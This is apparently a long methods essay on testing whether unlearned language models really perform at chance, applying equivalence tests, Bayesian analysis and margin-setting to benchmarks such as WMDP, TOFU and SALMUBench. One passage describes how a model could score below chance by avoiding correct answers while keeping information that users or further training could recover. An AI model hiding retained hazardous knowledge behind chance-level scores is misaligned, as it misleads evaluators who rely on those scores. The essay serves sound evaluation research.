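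Maini and colleagues defend their test as practical because it needs only one retain model. A stricter definition of unlearning requires many trained copies of each model, and they note that one competition's guidelines called for more than 500, which is not feasible for large language models. They also checked that retain models trained on different shares of the data, which should match, pass the test. Comparing these models with one another on the forget questions gave p-values between 0.77 and 0.99, while the model that had forgotten nothing failed clearly. These checks don't show how often the test would catch a model that had forgotten most but not all of the material, which is the case that matters for a claim of success.

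TOFU also pairs forget quality with "model utility", which combines nine measurements on questions the model should still answer well, and it tracks the probability and wording of the model's answers on the forget set. Utility matters because a model producing gibberish may assign equally low probabilities to right and wrong answers and so pass the forget quality test, as Maini and colleagues warn. (The model with random weights that they tested did not pass.) The paper's main conclusion, that the unlearning methods it tried mostly failed, rests on rejected null hypotheses, so the fallacy doesn't affect it. The problem arises when a later paper reports a high p-value as proof of success.

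*DP2Unlearning* (2025) takes a p-value of 0.05 or more as a sign of good forgetting. It argues that, with 4,000 instances, this threshold ignores minor shifts but still detects meaningful ones. This is the right kind of argument because it concerns what the test can detect. However, 4,000 is the size of the whole TOFU dataset. If the test runs on the forget set, as it does in the original benchmark, it uses at most 400 questions. With 400 questions, a gap of up to about 0.10 passes, compared with 0.03 with 4,000.

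Papers that report "forget quality" don't all interpret the test in the same direction. *SOUL* (2024) uses one minus the p-value and compares the forget set with the retain set, so a significant difference counts as success. This reverses the incentive, because a larger exam now improves the score. The choice of test inputs is also somewhat arbitrary. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) finds that forget quality depends heavily on whether the evaluator uses the original answers or paraphrases of them.

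In *SALMUBench*, Selvas-Sala, Kang and Gomez (2026) apply the same rule to models that match images with captions. They trained a clean model on about 400 million image-caption pairs, and a compromised model on the same pairs plus 60,000 sensitive ones that link invented people to details such as phone numbers and jobs. The goal of an unlearning method is to make the compromised model match the clean model on the sensitive pairs without losing general ability. The benchmark has ten metrics, each with its own significance test, and its protocol calls a p-value of at least 0.05 the ideal outcome for all of them. According to the protocol, such a result means that the method "has perfectly reached its target state".

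In practice this does less harm than one might expect. Selvas-Sala and colleagues publish the raw value of every metric next to its target, so readers can judge how far apart the two are. They also measure damage to related facts that the method was supposed to leave alone. The forget set has 30,468 pairs, so a model can't easily pass just because there is too little data.

Low power is a bigger problem in one of their side checks. They compared 100 synthetic faces with 100 real ones to see whether the two sets were similar, and found no significant difference. The gap was 0.09 according to the clean model and 0.17 according to the compromised one. With samples of this size, a gap has to reach about 0.2 to be significant. They concede that the sample limits the test's power and that subtler differences may exist, but still say the result validates the synthetic faces.

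Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation*, state a better rule for a similar problem. They ask people to tell simulated users from real ones, and they reject the claim that the two are indistinguishable if people can do it, but do not treat the claim as proven if people can't.

### The precedent in research on unconscious perception

Psychologists have argued about chance-level scores for much longer. To establish that people can perceive or learn something unconsciously, researchers typically need to show that the material affects behaviour and that people perform at chance when asked about it directly. The second finding is a null result, often from a short test. Finkbeiner (2011) calls this the null-sensitivity problem and traces the discussion to Reingold and Merikle (1988).

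*Detecting chance* (Rouder, Morey and colleagues, 2007) proposed a solution for studies of subliminal priming, in which an image or word flashes by too quickly for people to notice but still influences their next response. A companion paper, *A statistical model for discriminating between subliminal and near-liminal performance* (Morey, Speckman and Rouder, 2008), developed a Bayesian model to separate people who are truly at chance from those slightly above it. This "mass at chance" approach assigns some probability to true performance being exactly at chance, so the data can count in favour of that hypothesis as well as against it, whereas in an ordinary test they can only count against it.

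Vadillo, Konstantinidis and Shanks (2015), in *Underpowered samples, false negatives, and unconscious learning*, measured how badly this fallacy had affected research in one area. In the experiments they reviewed, participants search for a T among Ls. Some of the arrangements repeat, and participants gradually get faster at finding the T in those. Afterwards they take an awareness test, in which they try to recognise the repeated arrangements or guess where the T would be. If the result does not differ significantly from chance, researchers usually conclude that the learning was unconscious.

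The review covered 73 studies with 181 analyses of awareness tests. Although 78.5% of the analyses were non-significant, this is not strong support for unconscious learning. If no participants had been aware, only about 5% of the tests should have been significant, but 21.5% were. About two thirds of the experiments had scores above chance, when roughly half should have.

Vadillo and colleagues could calculate an effect size (the average departure from chance divided by the standard deviation across participants) for 96 of the analyses. The pooled effect was 0.31 (95% interval 0.24 to 0.37). When they removed every analysis that was significant on its own, the pooled effect was still 0.16 (interval 0.10 to 0.22), so tests that had each failed to find awareness showed it when combined. According to *Regressive research*, a later paper on the same problem, the average power of the awareness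 tests was only about 0.2.

Vadillo and colleagues found that tests with more trials were more likely to detect awareness. If journals' preference for significant results had exaggerated the pooled effect, we would expect the opposite, with significant results most common among the shorter and noisier tests. Vadillo and colleagues also cite an experiment in which the awareness score did not differ significantly from chance after 24 trials but did after 96.

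This didn't end the debate over whether the learning is unconscious. *Task-based memory systems in contextual-cueing of visual search and explicit recognition* recounts that Colagiuri and Livesey later used very large samples and found no relationship between how much people's search improved and how aware they were. That is also a null result, but the samples were large enough for it to provide some evidence. Meyen, Vadillo and colleagues (2023) took the other side of the debate in *No evidence for contextual cueing beyond explicit recognition*. Even if the learning turns out to be unconscious, the original awareness tests were too weak to establish it.

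In both psychology and unlearning research, the interesting claim requires a score at chance, and a weak test makes that score easier to get. Psychologists could pool dozens of small studies to find the error, but there may be only one short exam for a single unlearned checkpoint.

### When the exam is very long

Conversely, with enough questions, the difference test rejects 25% for departures too small to matter. For example, a model with a true accuracy of 26% has a known share of only 1.3%, but the test would reject 25% nearly two times in three on an exam with 10,000 questions. Altman and Bland acknowledge the general point at the start of their note, but they consider the misreading of non-significant results a far greater problem in medicine.

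Wagenmakers (2011), criticising a set of psychology experiments, argues that ordinary tests overstate the evidence against the null hypothesis, and do so more as samples get larger. Suppose a model gets 2,586 of 10,000 questions right, just enough to reject 25% accuracy. That score is about 13 times as probable if true accuracy is 25% as if every accuracy from 0% to 100% were equally likely. But it is about seven times as probable if true accuracy is 26% as if it is 25%. The data are most consistent with an accuracy very close to 25%, perhaps slightly above it, and "significantly different from chance" describes this poorly.

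The same difficulty arises in the benchmarks. TOFU's checks include a pretrained model that never saw the invented authors. Maini and colleagues describe it as indistinguishable from the retain models on the forget sets, but its p-values are 0.165 on the 40-question set, 0.030 on the 200-question set and 0.003 on the 400-question set. At the usual threshold, it fails on the two larger sets even though it has nothing to forget. The retain models had learned about other invented authors, which may well have changed how they rate answers of this kind.

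In SALMUBench, four methods match the clean model's score of 0.001 on the main forgetting metric to three decimal places, but none of them counts as statistically indistinguishable from it. The test compares ranks image by image, so the averages can agree while the ranks differ. Only two results in the benchmark's main comparison pass their tests, and both concern general ability. Selvas-Sala and colleagues also compared their clean model with an independently trained one that never saw the sensitive pairs. The average similarity between images and their sensitive captions was 0.142 for one model and 0.149 for the other. With 30,468 pairs, a gap of just over one percentage point between the two distributions is enough to fail the test, so two clean models might well fail it against each other. The paper describes strict indistinguishability as the theoretical ideal and a return to roughly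 the clean models' level as the practical goal.

A difference test doesn't let researchers specify how large a departure from chance matters, so the range of scores that pass, meaning they don't differ significantly from chance, depends on the number of questions. If chance is 25%, any score from 17% to 34% passes on 100 questions, but on 10,000 a score has to lie between about 24.2% and 25.8%. Researchers would do better to choose the margin themselves before they see the data, as an equivalence test requires.

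## Equivalence tests for chance-level accuracy

An equivalence test reverses the usual hypotheses. Researchers first choose a margin, d. The null hypothesis is then that true accuracy is at or below 25% − d, or at or above 25% + d, and they can claim closeness to chance only if the data reject both possibilities. With a margin of 5 points, for example, the data have to rule out every accuracy of 20% or less and every accuracy of 30% or more. (Justifying a margin is a separate problem, so treat the 5 points as an illustration.)

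The method comes from drug regulation. Most generic drugs in the United States and Europe need evidence of bioequivalence, meaning that they reach blood levels similar to those of the brand-name version. Berger and Hsu (1996), in *Bioequivalence trials, intersection-union tests and equivalence confidence sets*, describe this as an unusual problem in which the researcher hopes to show practical equivalence instead of a significant difference. A common rule, which Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) quote in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, requires the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the two drugs' blood levels to lie between 0.80 and 1.25.

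### Two one-sided tests

The standard procedure is called TOST, for "two one-sided tests". Schuirmann (1987), who worked at the US Food and Drug Administration, set out its advantages in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*. His version uses t tests on average blood levels. For x correct answers out of n, the steps are:

1. Choose d before seeing the score.
2. Assume that true accuracy is exactly 25% − d, and calculate the probability of x or more correct answers.
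3. Assume that true accuracy is exactly 25% + d, and calculate the probability of x or fewer correct answers.
4. Conclude that the model is equivalent to chance if both probabilities are at most 5%.

The exact version takes the two probabilities from the binomial distribution:

p_lower = Σⱼ₌ₓⁿ C(n, j) (0.25 − d)ʲ (0.75 + d)ⁿ⁻ʲ

p_upper = Σⱼ₌₀ˣ C(n, j) (0.25 + d)ʲ (0.75 − d)ⁿ⁻ʲ

The p-values only need to be calculated at the two edges of the margin. A model with a true accuracy of 35% is even less likely than one with 30% to get x or fewer right, so data that rule out 30% also rule out every higher accuracy.

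After unlearning with RMU, Zephyr-7B answered 28.2% of 1,987 cybersecurity questions correctly, which means 560 or 561 correct answers. A model with 20% accuracy would almost never get 560 or more right, so p_lower is close to zero. A model with 30% accuracy would average 596 correct answers and get 560 or fewer about 4% of the time, so p_upper is 0.04. Both p-values are below 5%, so the model counts as equivalent to chance within 5 percentage points. Since both tests have to succeed, researchers usually report only the larger p-value, as Lakens (2017) does in *Equivalence Tests*, a guide for psychologists.

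For large exams, a normal approximation gives nearly the same answer:

z_lower = (p̂ − 0.20) / √(0.20 × 0.80/n)

z_upper = (p̂ − 0.30) / √(0.30 × 0.70/n)

The model passes if z_lower is at least 1.645 and z_upper is at most −1.645. For the RMU score they are 9.1 and −1.77.

Running both tests at the 5% level keeps the chance of falsely claiming equivalence at or below 5%, not 10%. True accuracy can't be both below 20% and above 30%, so only one of the two null hypotheses can be true. If true accuracy is 30%, a false claim of equivalence requires the upper test to reject 30%, which happens at most 5% of the time. Requiring the lower test to reject as well can't make the error more likely. This is called an intersection-union test. *Roger Berger on Stephen Senn's "Blood Simple" with a response by Senn* (Berger and Senn, 2014) contrasts it with the union-intersection test, where each individual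 test needs a stricter level than the overall one. A claim that at least one of twelve exam categories differs from chance calls for a union-intersection test, because a rejection in any one of the twelve tests would be enough to make the claim.

### Why the matching interval is 90%

As Tomek and colleagues point out, researchers can reach the same decision by checking whether a 90% confidence interval lies wholly inside the margin. The lower end of the 90% Clopper-Pearson interval is the accuracy at which x or more correct answers would have a probability of 5%. That probability rises with accuracy, so the lower end is above 20% exactly when p_lower is below 5%. The same argument applies to the upper end and 30%. Likewise, the 90% Wilson interval matches the z version of the test.

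A 95% interval would leave only 2.5% in each tail, making the test stricter than its stated level. The choice of interval changes the result for RMU's cybersecurity score, because the 90% interval, from 26.5% to 29.9%, lies inside the margin, but the 95% interval extends beyond it to 30.2%.

The 90% interval also has to be equal-tailed, as *Assessing individual equivalence in parallel group and crossover designs* specifies for TOST. Suppose a 90% interval fell entirely below the true accuracy 9% of the time and entirely above it 1% of the time. A model with a true accuracy of 30% would then pass about 9% of the time.

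### The older approach through power

A more obvious way to use the difference test is to require both a non-significant result and enough power, say 80%, to have detected a true accuracy of 30%. Drug researchers did this for years, and Schuirmann calls it the power approach. It improves on ignoring power, but better data can make the test harder to pass.

In one of his examples, the margin is 20 units either side of zero and the observed difference is 10. Under the power approach, the drugs count as equivalent when the standard error is 6 but not when it is 2, because the difference is then significant. The same thing happens with exams. Suppose a model gets 183 of 650 questions right, or 28.2%. This does not differ significantly from 25%, and the test would have detected a true accuracy of 30% about 82% of the time, so the score counts as equivalent to chance under the power approach. RMU's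 28.2% on 1,987 questions does not, because with three times as much data the same score differs significantly from 25%. TOST gives more sensible results, with a p-value of 0.16 for the 650 questions and 0.04 for the 1,987.

The power approach also has an unpredictable error rate. Schuirmann calculated how often it would declare two drugs equivalent when their true difference was right at the edge of the margin. The worst case was 6.0% for a study with 10 degrees of freedom (roughly 12 patients) and 9.6% for one with 40 degrees of freedom, and it approaches 20% as studies grow. The error rate falls almost to zero for very precise studies, but the procedure then also rejects many drugs that are equivalent.

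Berger and Hsu derive a test that is more powerful than TOST, the regulators' standard procedure. Lakens thinks the improved versions gain too little power to justify the extra complexity, and I agree for a benchmark with more than a thousand questions.

### Four possible verdicts

The difference test and the equivalence test can each be significant or not, and Lakens recommends distinguishing the four possible outcomes. The following table gives an example of each, using a margin of 5 points. The RMU scores are for Zephyr-7B, and the intervals are exact.

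| Result | Significantly different from 25%? | Larger TOST p-value | 90% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, cybersecurity: 28.2% of 1,987 | Yes (z = 3.3) | 0.04 | 26.5% to 29.9% | Different, but equivalent |
| RMU, biology: 31.2% of 1,273 | Yes (z = 5.1) | 0.83 | 29.0% to 33.4% | Different, equivalence not shown |
| CUT, cybersecurity: 24.9% of 2,225 | No (z = −0.1) | Below 0.000001 | 23.4% to 26.5% | No difference found, equivalent |
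| Invented exam: 25 of 100 | No (z = 0) | 0.16 | About 18% to 33% | Undetermined |

A model's accuracy can be both significantly different from chance and equivalent to it, because the two tests address different claims. RMU's cybersecurity accuracy is almost certainly above 25% and probably below 30%. Whether that gap from chance is small enough to ignore depends on the margin. A score of 28.2% corresponds to knowing about 4% of the cybersecurity questions, or 85 of them, and the upper end of the interval corresponds to about 130. The margin is too wide for anyone who would worry about a model that knew 130 of these answers.

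The equivalence result is also fragile. The model would have failed the test with more than 562 correct answers. Clustering by source could also reverse the result, since it would only have to increase the standard error by less than a tenth. Under the assumptions of the earlier cluster calculation, three questions per source would be enough, compared with about 15 to overturn the finding that the model differs from chance.

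RMU's biology score, 31.2%, is already outside the margin, so more questions would not show equivalence unless they also lowered the score. But the failed equivalence test does not establish that true accuracy is above 30%. As Schuirmann notes about drugs, failing to reject the null hypothesis means only that the study has not shown equivalence, and a later study of the same products might. A test shows that a model is outside the margin only if the whole interval is outside. RMU's biology score on Mixtral-8x7B, 34.0%, meets this condition, with a 90% interval of about 32% to 36%.

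A score inside the margin can also fail the test if its interval extends outside the margin. RMU's cybersecurity score on Yi-34B is 29.0% and CUT's biology score is 29.3%, but their intervals extend to about 31%. Of the eight scores from 2024 in the earlier table, only the two cybersecurity scores in the table above pass with a margin of 5 points.

CUT's 24.9% is the most convincing result, because the interval reaches only 1.6 points below chance and 1.5 above it. This supports the conclusion that the difference test alone could not. The invented exam's score of exactly 25% is even closer to chance but supports almost nothing. No score on 100 questions could pass both tests, because the lower test requires at least 28 correct answers and the upper test requires at most 22. A team that checks these requirements before running the exam can avoid collecting data that could not support its claim.

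### A bound from above, or on both sides

A team that only worries about remaining hazardous knowledge might drop the lower test. It would then test the null hypothesis that true accuracy is 30% or more, and rejecting it would support the claim that accuracy is below 30%. Lakens describes this as a test for inferiority, which is an equivalence test with no lower bound. For scores near 25% on a long exam, it almost always agrees with TOST because the upper test decides the result. The two can disagree when scores are well below chance. For example, a model that gets 10% of the biology questions right easily passes the inferiority test but fails TOST.

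The argument for the one-sided test is that the danger comes from correct answers. A person who asks an unlearned model for help with a pathogen gains little from a wrong answer, however the model arrived at it. Low scores can also have a harmless explanation. A model that has no knowledge of the subject and always answers D will score 18% if D is correct for 18% of the questions, and a two-sided test would count that low score against it.

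On the other hand, a model can't reliably score far below chance on a well-shuffled exam without information about the right answers. Suppose it recognises and avoids the correct option on a share a of the questions, and guesses uniformly on the rest. Its accuracy is then

accuracy = (1 − a)/4

and therefore

a = 1 − 4 × accuracy.

An accuracy of 20%, 5 points below chance, means that the model avoids the correct answer on 20% of the questions. An accuracy of 30%, 5 points above chance, means that it knows the answer to only 6.7%. A symmetric margin therefore allows three times as many avoided answers as known ones.

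How much a user could recover from such a model depends on what the user can see. For example, a model might have an accuracy of 15% and avoid the right answer on 40% of the questions. Someone who sees only its chosen letter could cross that letter out and guess among the other three, but would be right just 28.3% of the time, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing. If the model avoids correct options by ranking them last, someone who sees the scores for all four letters could recover the answers to 40% of the exam by picking the lowest-ranked letter. Further training might also undo the avoidance more easily than it could teach the material from scratch, although an accuracy score can't show whether it would.

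Unlearning methods could produce such models unintentionally. The EvoMU score keeps rising as accuracy falls below 25%, so tuning a method to maximize it would push models in this direction.

I think the choice between the upper test alone and both tests should depend on the wording of the claim. "This model's accuracy is below 30%" needs only the upper test, and may be enough for a decision about ordinary use. "This model performs at chance" needs both, as does any suggestion that the knowledge is gone. Running both adds little work, since both p-values come from the same answers. The upper test also has low power on short exams. On 100 questions, a pure guesser passes it only by scoring below chance, with 22 or fewer right, which happens about 29% of the time.

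Even the two-sided test can miss retained information when its effects on accuracy cancel out. On four-option questions, a model that knows 5% of the answers, avoids the correct answer on another 15%, and guesses on the rest has an expected accuracy of 25%. Detecting this requires looking at individual questions.

### Two designs from 2026

Researchers have begun to use equivalence tests in related problems. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, by Habbati and colleagues, concerns image classifiers that have to forget one class of image, such as cats. The SalUn method changes only the weights that seem most relevant to that class. To find out whether this selection matters, Habbati and colleagues compared it with selecting the same number of weights at random and with letting all the weights change, keeping all other training conditions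 the same.

The main measure is how easily an attacker could recover the forgotten class from the model's internal activity. The attacker averages the activity for five images of the class and counts how many other images of that class lie closest to this average. The test is paired, using the difference in recovery between two conditions for each of the ten classes. If these differences have mean D and standard error SE, the two test statistics are (D + 5)/SE and (D − 5)/SE. With ten classes, the conditions count as equivalent within 5 points if the first statistic is above 1.83 and the second is below −1.83.

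The experiment used two standard datasets of small images. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, and CIFAR-100 has a hundred finer ones, of which the researchers tested ten.

| Comparison | CIFAR-10 difference | TOST p-value | CIFAR-100 difference | TOST p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SalUn and no restriction | −0.4 points | Below 0.001 | −1.9 points | 0.20 |
| Random selection and no restriction | +0.3 points | Below 0.001 | −0.7 points | 0.17 |
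| SalUn and random selection | −0.6 points | Below 0.001 | −1.2 points | 0.08 |

On CIFAR-10, all three pairs were equivalent. On CIFAR-100, the differences were still small, but the tests found neither equivalence nor a significant difference for any pair, so Habbati and colleagues report the result as undetermined. Recovery varied by about 13 points from class to class, and they estimate that they would have needed about 40 classes for adequate power. They then used a less noisy measure, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity, and found the three conditions equivalent on both datasets.

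Methods can be equivalent even if none of them worked. On CIFAR-10, an attacker could recover 93% to 94% of the forgotten images under all three conditions, compared with 41.5% for a model retrained without the class. Yet none of the unlearned models classified any image of the forgotten class correctly, so a test of their ordinary answers would have found no remaining knowledge of it. On CIFAR-100, average recovery was 25.5% for both SalUn and the retrained model, and the difference test was not significant. Habbati and colleagues explicitly decline to conclude that SalUn is as good as retraining. Their caution seems right, because recovery on the less noisy measure was 92.5% after SalUn and 87.4% after retraining.

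Qi, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a test that is closer to a chance-level exam. Their benchmark, *WITNESSGYM*, tests whether coding agents can demonstrate that a reported bug is real. The bugs are artificial, so the team wanted to show that they look like real ones. They matched 700 artificial bugs with 700 historical ones and asked two language models, GPT-5.6-Terra and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to tell them apart. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, and the team required the whole 90% interval to lie between 45% and 55%.

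Each model judged every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and every single code change three times.

| Task | Judge | Correct | Accuracy | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | GPT-5.6-Terra | 723 of 1,400 | 51.6% | 49.1% to 54.2% |
| Pairs | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 730 of 1,400 | 52.1% | 49.6% to 54.6% |
| Single changes | GPT-5.6-Terra | 2,173 of 4,200 | 51.7% | 50.1% to 53.4% |
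| Single changes | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2,189 of 4,200 | 52.1% | 50.5% to 53.7% |

All four intervals are inside the margin, including the two for single changes that lie wholly above 50%. A 95% interval for Claude Sonnet 4.6 would probably still exclude 50%, so this is another result that differs significantly from chance but is equivalent to it within the margin. Because the design in *WITNESSGYM* has a stated margin, it can support a claim of indistinguishability, which the rule from Liu and colleagues for simulated users could only refute.

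Qi and colleagues also account for clustering by resampling whole groups of related judgments 10,000 times. For single changes, the resulting interval is more than a quarter wider than one from a binomial formula.

The same study checks that its judges can detect artificial bugs. For 100 of the pairs, the team added obvious signs of artificial editing, such as pointless helper functions and odd comments. The two judges picked the historical bug 92.0% and 84.5% of the time, above the 80% the team had required. Without such a check, chance-level accuracy could mean that the judges were careless or did not understand the task. For an unlearned model, the score before unlearning provides part of this check. Zephyr-7B scored 63.7% on biology before unlearning, which shows that the exam can detect knowledge that a model has and shows.

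Qi and colleagues report that equivalence is not established for one of the study's additional measures, which is how well Claude Sonnet 4.6's stated probabilities separated the two kinds of bug when it judged pairs. The interval ran from 0.495 to 0.553, just over the limit of 0.55. They also warn against reading the overall result as a stable verdict on each code change, because the same judge gave conflicting labels to about 60% of the changes when it looked at them three times.

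### Bayesian versions

TOST controls how often researchers would wrongly claim equivalence in the long run, but it does not give the probability that a particular model's accuracy is inside the margin. A Bayesian analysis gives that probability if researchers specify a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each accuracy was before the exam.

The simplest prior treats every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After x correct answers out of n, the posterior (the updated distribution) is a Beta distribution with parameters x + 1 and n − x + 1. For 25 correct out of 100, this is Beta(26, 76). About 10% of it lies below an accuracy of 20% and about 15% lies above 30%, so the probability that the model's accuracy is within the 20% to 30% margin is about 76%. This probability is more informative than "undetermined", but it leaves about one chance in four that the claim is false.

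For RMU's cybersecurity score, the same prior gives a probability of about 96% that accuracy is within the margin. This is close to one minus the TOST p-value of 0.04, because almost all the doubt is on one side. When there is doubt on both sides, the two methods can disagree, because the posterior probability accounts for both risks together while TOST only requires each to be small. For example, a model that gets 57 of 230 questions right has a TOST p-value of about 0.047, so it passes at the 5% level. But the posterior puts about 3% below the lower limit and 4% above the upper limit, which leaves 92% inside, so researchers who require a posterior probability of 95% would not accept the claim.

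A confident prior can cause disagreement in the other direction. A team that is already fairly confident in its unlearning method might use a Beta(50, 150) prior, which is like having seen 50 correct answers out of 200 before the exam. If the model then answers 25 of 100 questions correctly, the posterior probability that its accuracy is inside the margin is 95.5%. The team could announce success even though no score on this exam could pass TOST, and two thirds of the information would have come from its own prior. This is a sensible way to combine evidence if earlier data justify the prior, but readers who don't share the team's confidence have no reason to accept the result.

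A Bayes factor measures how far the data shift the odds between two hypotheses, in this case that accuracy is inside the margin and that it is outside. Under the uniform prior, 10% of the possible accuracies are inside, so the odds of being inside start at 1 to 9. After 25 correct answers out of 100, they rise to about 3.1 to 1. The Bayes factor is the new odds divided by the starting odds, or about 28, which many researchers would call strong evidence for equivalence, although TOST is inconclusive on the same data.

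The Bayes factor is large because 60% and 90% are plausible accuracies for an unlearned model under the uniform prior, and 25 correct answers out of 100 are strong evidence against both. If we consider only accuracies between 10% and 40%, the Bayes factor falls to about 6. The posterior probability stays at about 76% because the data had already ruled out nearly everything outside that range. The Bayes factor for a claim about unlearning is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also states which alternative accuracies were considered plausible.

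A Bayes factor can also test the hypothesis that accuracy is exactly 25%, an approach similar to the "mass at chance" models used in research on unconscious perception. RMU's cybersecurity score is about five times as probable under the uniform prior as under an accuracy of exactly 25%. This is moderate evidence against exact chance, but the posterior probability that accuracy is near chance is 96%, so the result is the Bayesian counterpart of "different, but equivalent".

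Lakens regards Bayesian and ordinary tests as addressing complementary questions and suggests reporting both. Lindley (1998) argues in *Decision Analysis and Bioequivalence Trials* that declaring two drugs equivalent is a decision and not purely an inference, and that a method based on the losses from each outcome gives seriously different results from the usual significance tests.

In the simplest version of this idea, clearing an unsafe model costs L₁ and holding back a safe one costs L₂. Clearing the model has the lower expected cost if

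P(inside the margin) / P(outside the margin) > L₁ / L₂.

If wrongly clearing a model is 19 times as bad as wrongly failing it, the required probability is 95%, and RMU's cybersecurity result just passes. A ratio of 99 may be more realistic for knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, but it raises the required probability to 99%, which the result doesn't meet.

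## How close to chance is close enough

RMU's biology score on Zephyr-7B failed the equivalence test at a margin of 5 points. At a margin of 10 points, the same 397 correct answers pass with a p-value of 0.002. Any score passes if the margin is wide enough. Even the model before unlearning, which scored 63.7%, would count as equivalent to chance at a margin of 41 points. A claim of equivalence therefore means little without its margin, and a team that makes one has to defend the margin as well as the score.

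The same problem arises in medical research. *Systemic Biomarkers Do Not Discriminate Psoriasis, Atopic Dermatitis and Their Coexistence* made 48 comparisons of biomarkers in people with skin disease. On its scale of effect sizes, 26 were equivalent at a margin of 0.11, 38 at 0.147 and all 48 at 0.20. *Conditional equivalence testing* explains that equivalence means nothing if the margin is too wide, and that a study has little chance of showing it if the margin is too narrow. It also notes that the people with a stake in the result generally don't agree on what the margin should be.

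### The smallest passing margin

The smallest passing margin is the narrowest margin at which a result would pass TOST at the 5% level. It equals the distance from 25% to whichever end of the 90% confidence interval is farther away. For RMU's biology score, the interval runs from 29.0% to 33.4%, so the smallest passing margin is about 8.4 points. On a long exam, a reader can get close to this with a calculator:

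smallest passing margin ≈ |p̂ − 0.25| + 1.645 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

where p̂ is the observed score and n is the number of questions. For 31.2% of 1,273 questions, this gives 8.3 points.

The idea dates back to at least 2007. *Conditional equivalence testing* lists Meyners's "least equivalent allowable difference", from that year, as one option for researchers who have no obvious margin.

The smallest passing margin combines how far a score is from chance with how precisely the exam measured it. The invented exam with 25 correct answers out of 100 has a margin of about 8 points, almost the same as RMU's on biology. The two exams therefore rule out departures from chance of about the same size, even though RMU's score is more than 6 points higher.

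### Margins as known questions

A margin in accuracy points is easier to judge when converted with the known-share formula. An accuracy of 30%, the upper edge of a 5-point margin, corresponds to a known share of 6.7%, or about 85 of the 1,273 biology questions. A 10-point margin allows a known share of 13.3%, or about 170 questions, and even a 1-point margin allows about 17.

Whether 85 retained answers are negligible depends on which ones they are. Suppose all 85 are among the 228 questions on dual-use virology. The model would then have retained 37% of the answers in that category and, with guesses on the rest, would score about 53% on it, while its overall accuracy would still be only 30%. The equivalence test weights every question equally, so it can't distinguish this model from one that retained 85 unrelated facts.

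The questions also differ in how much a correct answer would help someone. Li and colleagues say their material on reconstructing viruses and on expanding access to pathogens is mostly knowledge that a low-skilled person could find through routine online searches. A model that retains it may add little to what that person could already learn. They also point out that a high score doesn't make a model dangerous by itself, because the model may be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps, but someone who is stuck on one step may need only one answer.

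A single margin on overall accuracy is therefore a weak safeguard when a few facts matter much more than the rest. A team in that position could also list the critical questions in advance and require the model to fail each one.

### Setting the margin by harm

The most direct approach is to find out how much remaining knowledge would matter to someone. In pain research, for example, patients with lower back pain mark its intensity on a 100 mm line, and *Making 'null effects' informative* reports that it takes a change of 9 mm for them to say they feel slightly better instead of the same. Researchers can treat smaller differences as negligible because patients don't notice them.

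An equivalent study for unlearning would give people models that know different shares of the answers, ask them to plan a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task, and find the share at which people start to do better. The closest evidence in the WMDP paper is the check on private, more dangerous biology questions, which indicates that accuracy on the public and private questions falls together. The check does not measure how much a model with a given score would help a person.

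Equivalence within a margin on one measure may also fail to ensure similar results on the outcome that matters. Liu and colleagues found two of their simulated users equivalent, within a margin of 0.15, in how strongly their openness depended on the other party's behaviour. Yet when these simulators were used to rank twelve companion systems, switching between them moved a system by up to three places. Rerunning the reference simulator with a new random seed moved no system by more than one place.

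Without a study of this kind, a harm-based margin depends on expert judgement. The judgement is still useful if the experts state the margin as the number of questions the model can know the answers to, and explain why they would accept that number, because other people can then disagree with it.

### Using a model that never saw the material

Another option is to use the score of a model that never trained on the hazardous material as the baseline. The chance score of 25% was a substitute for that baseline, and there is evidence that it is sometimes a poor one.

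Easley and Farquhar (2026), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, rated a sample of 128 WMDP cybersecurity questions and judged that 20 of them did not test dangerous knowledge. One asked which command changes a file's permissions. A method that removed only dangerous knowledge would leave the answers to these questions intact. The model they used, Gemma 2 9B, scored 58% on the cybersecurity set before unlearning. If it kept that accuracy on the harmless questions and guessed on the rest, it would score

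(108 × 0.25 + 20 × 0.58) / 128 ≈ 30%.

If it knew all the harmless answers, it would score 37%, the same as their own method. Under either assumption, perfectly targeted unlearning would fail an equivalence test with a 5-point margin around 25%.

The same calculation changes the interpretation of RMU's cybersecurity result. Zephyr-7B scored 44.0% before unlearning, so its expected score after losing only the dangerous knowledge is 28.0%, almost the same as RMU's 28.2%. But Li and colleagues report that RMU also greatly reduced accuracy on the computer security section of MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects, so it removed harmless knowledge too. Some of the remaining accuracy may well come from dangerous questions, so the close match doesn't show that RMU removed exactly the right material.

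The estimate is also rough. With 20 harmless questions in a sample of 128, the 95% interval for their true share runs from about 10% to 23%. If Gemma keeps its original accuracy on the harmless questions, its expected score is therefore between 28% and 33%. Other raters might also disagree about which questions are harmless and which are dangerous.

The gap is much larger on TOFU, the benchmark with invented authors. Easley and Farquhar turned its questions into a multiple-choice exam and found that Gemma scored well above 63% without any training on those authors. Their example of a faulty question asks how an author uses her Chilean background. It has six options, so uniform guessing would score about 17%. All six mention that background, but five include wording that marks them as wrong or unrelated to it, so a model can pick the sixth without knowing about the author. Easley and Farquhar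 removed the questions that a model could answer this way.

A more direct method is to train the comparison model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text about dual-use biology. The models have the same architecture and were trained on the same amount of text, so a filtered model's score estimates what the ordinary one would have scored without the material. This estimate may be somewhat low, because the filters were designed to remove too much rather than too little. It also applies only to models trained on similar data.

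A comparison model's score is a better centre for the margin than 25%, but someone still has to decide how far above that score the unlearned model may be.

### Keeping a fraction of the original advantage

Non-inferiority trials test whether a new drug is not much worse than an established one. Researchers often set the margin as a fraction of the established drug's advantage over a placebo. An unlearning team could likewise set its margin as a fraction of the original model's advantage over chance. Zephyr-7B's advantage on biology was 38.7 points, so allowing 20% of it to remain would give a margin of 7.7 points.

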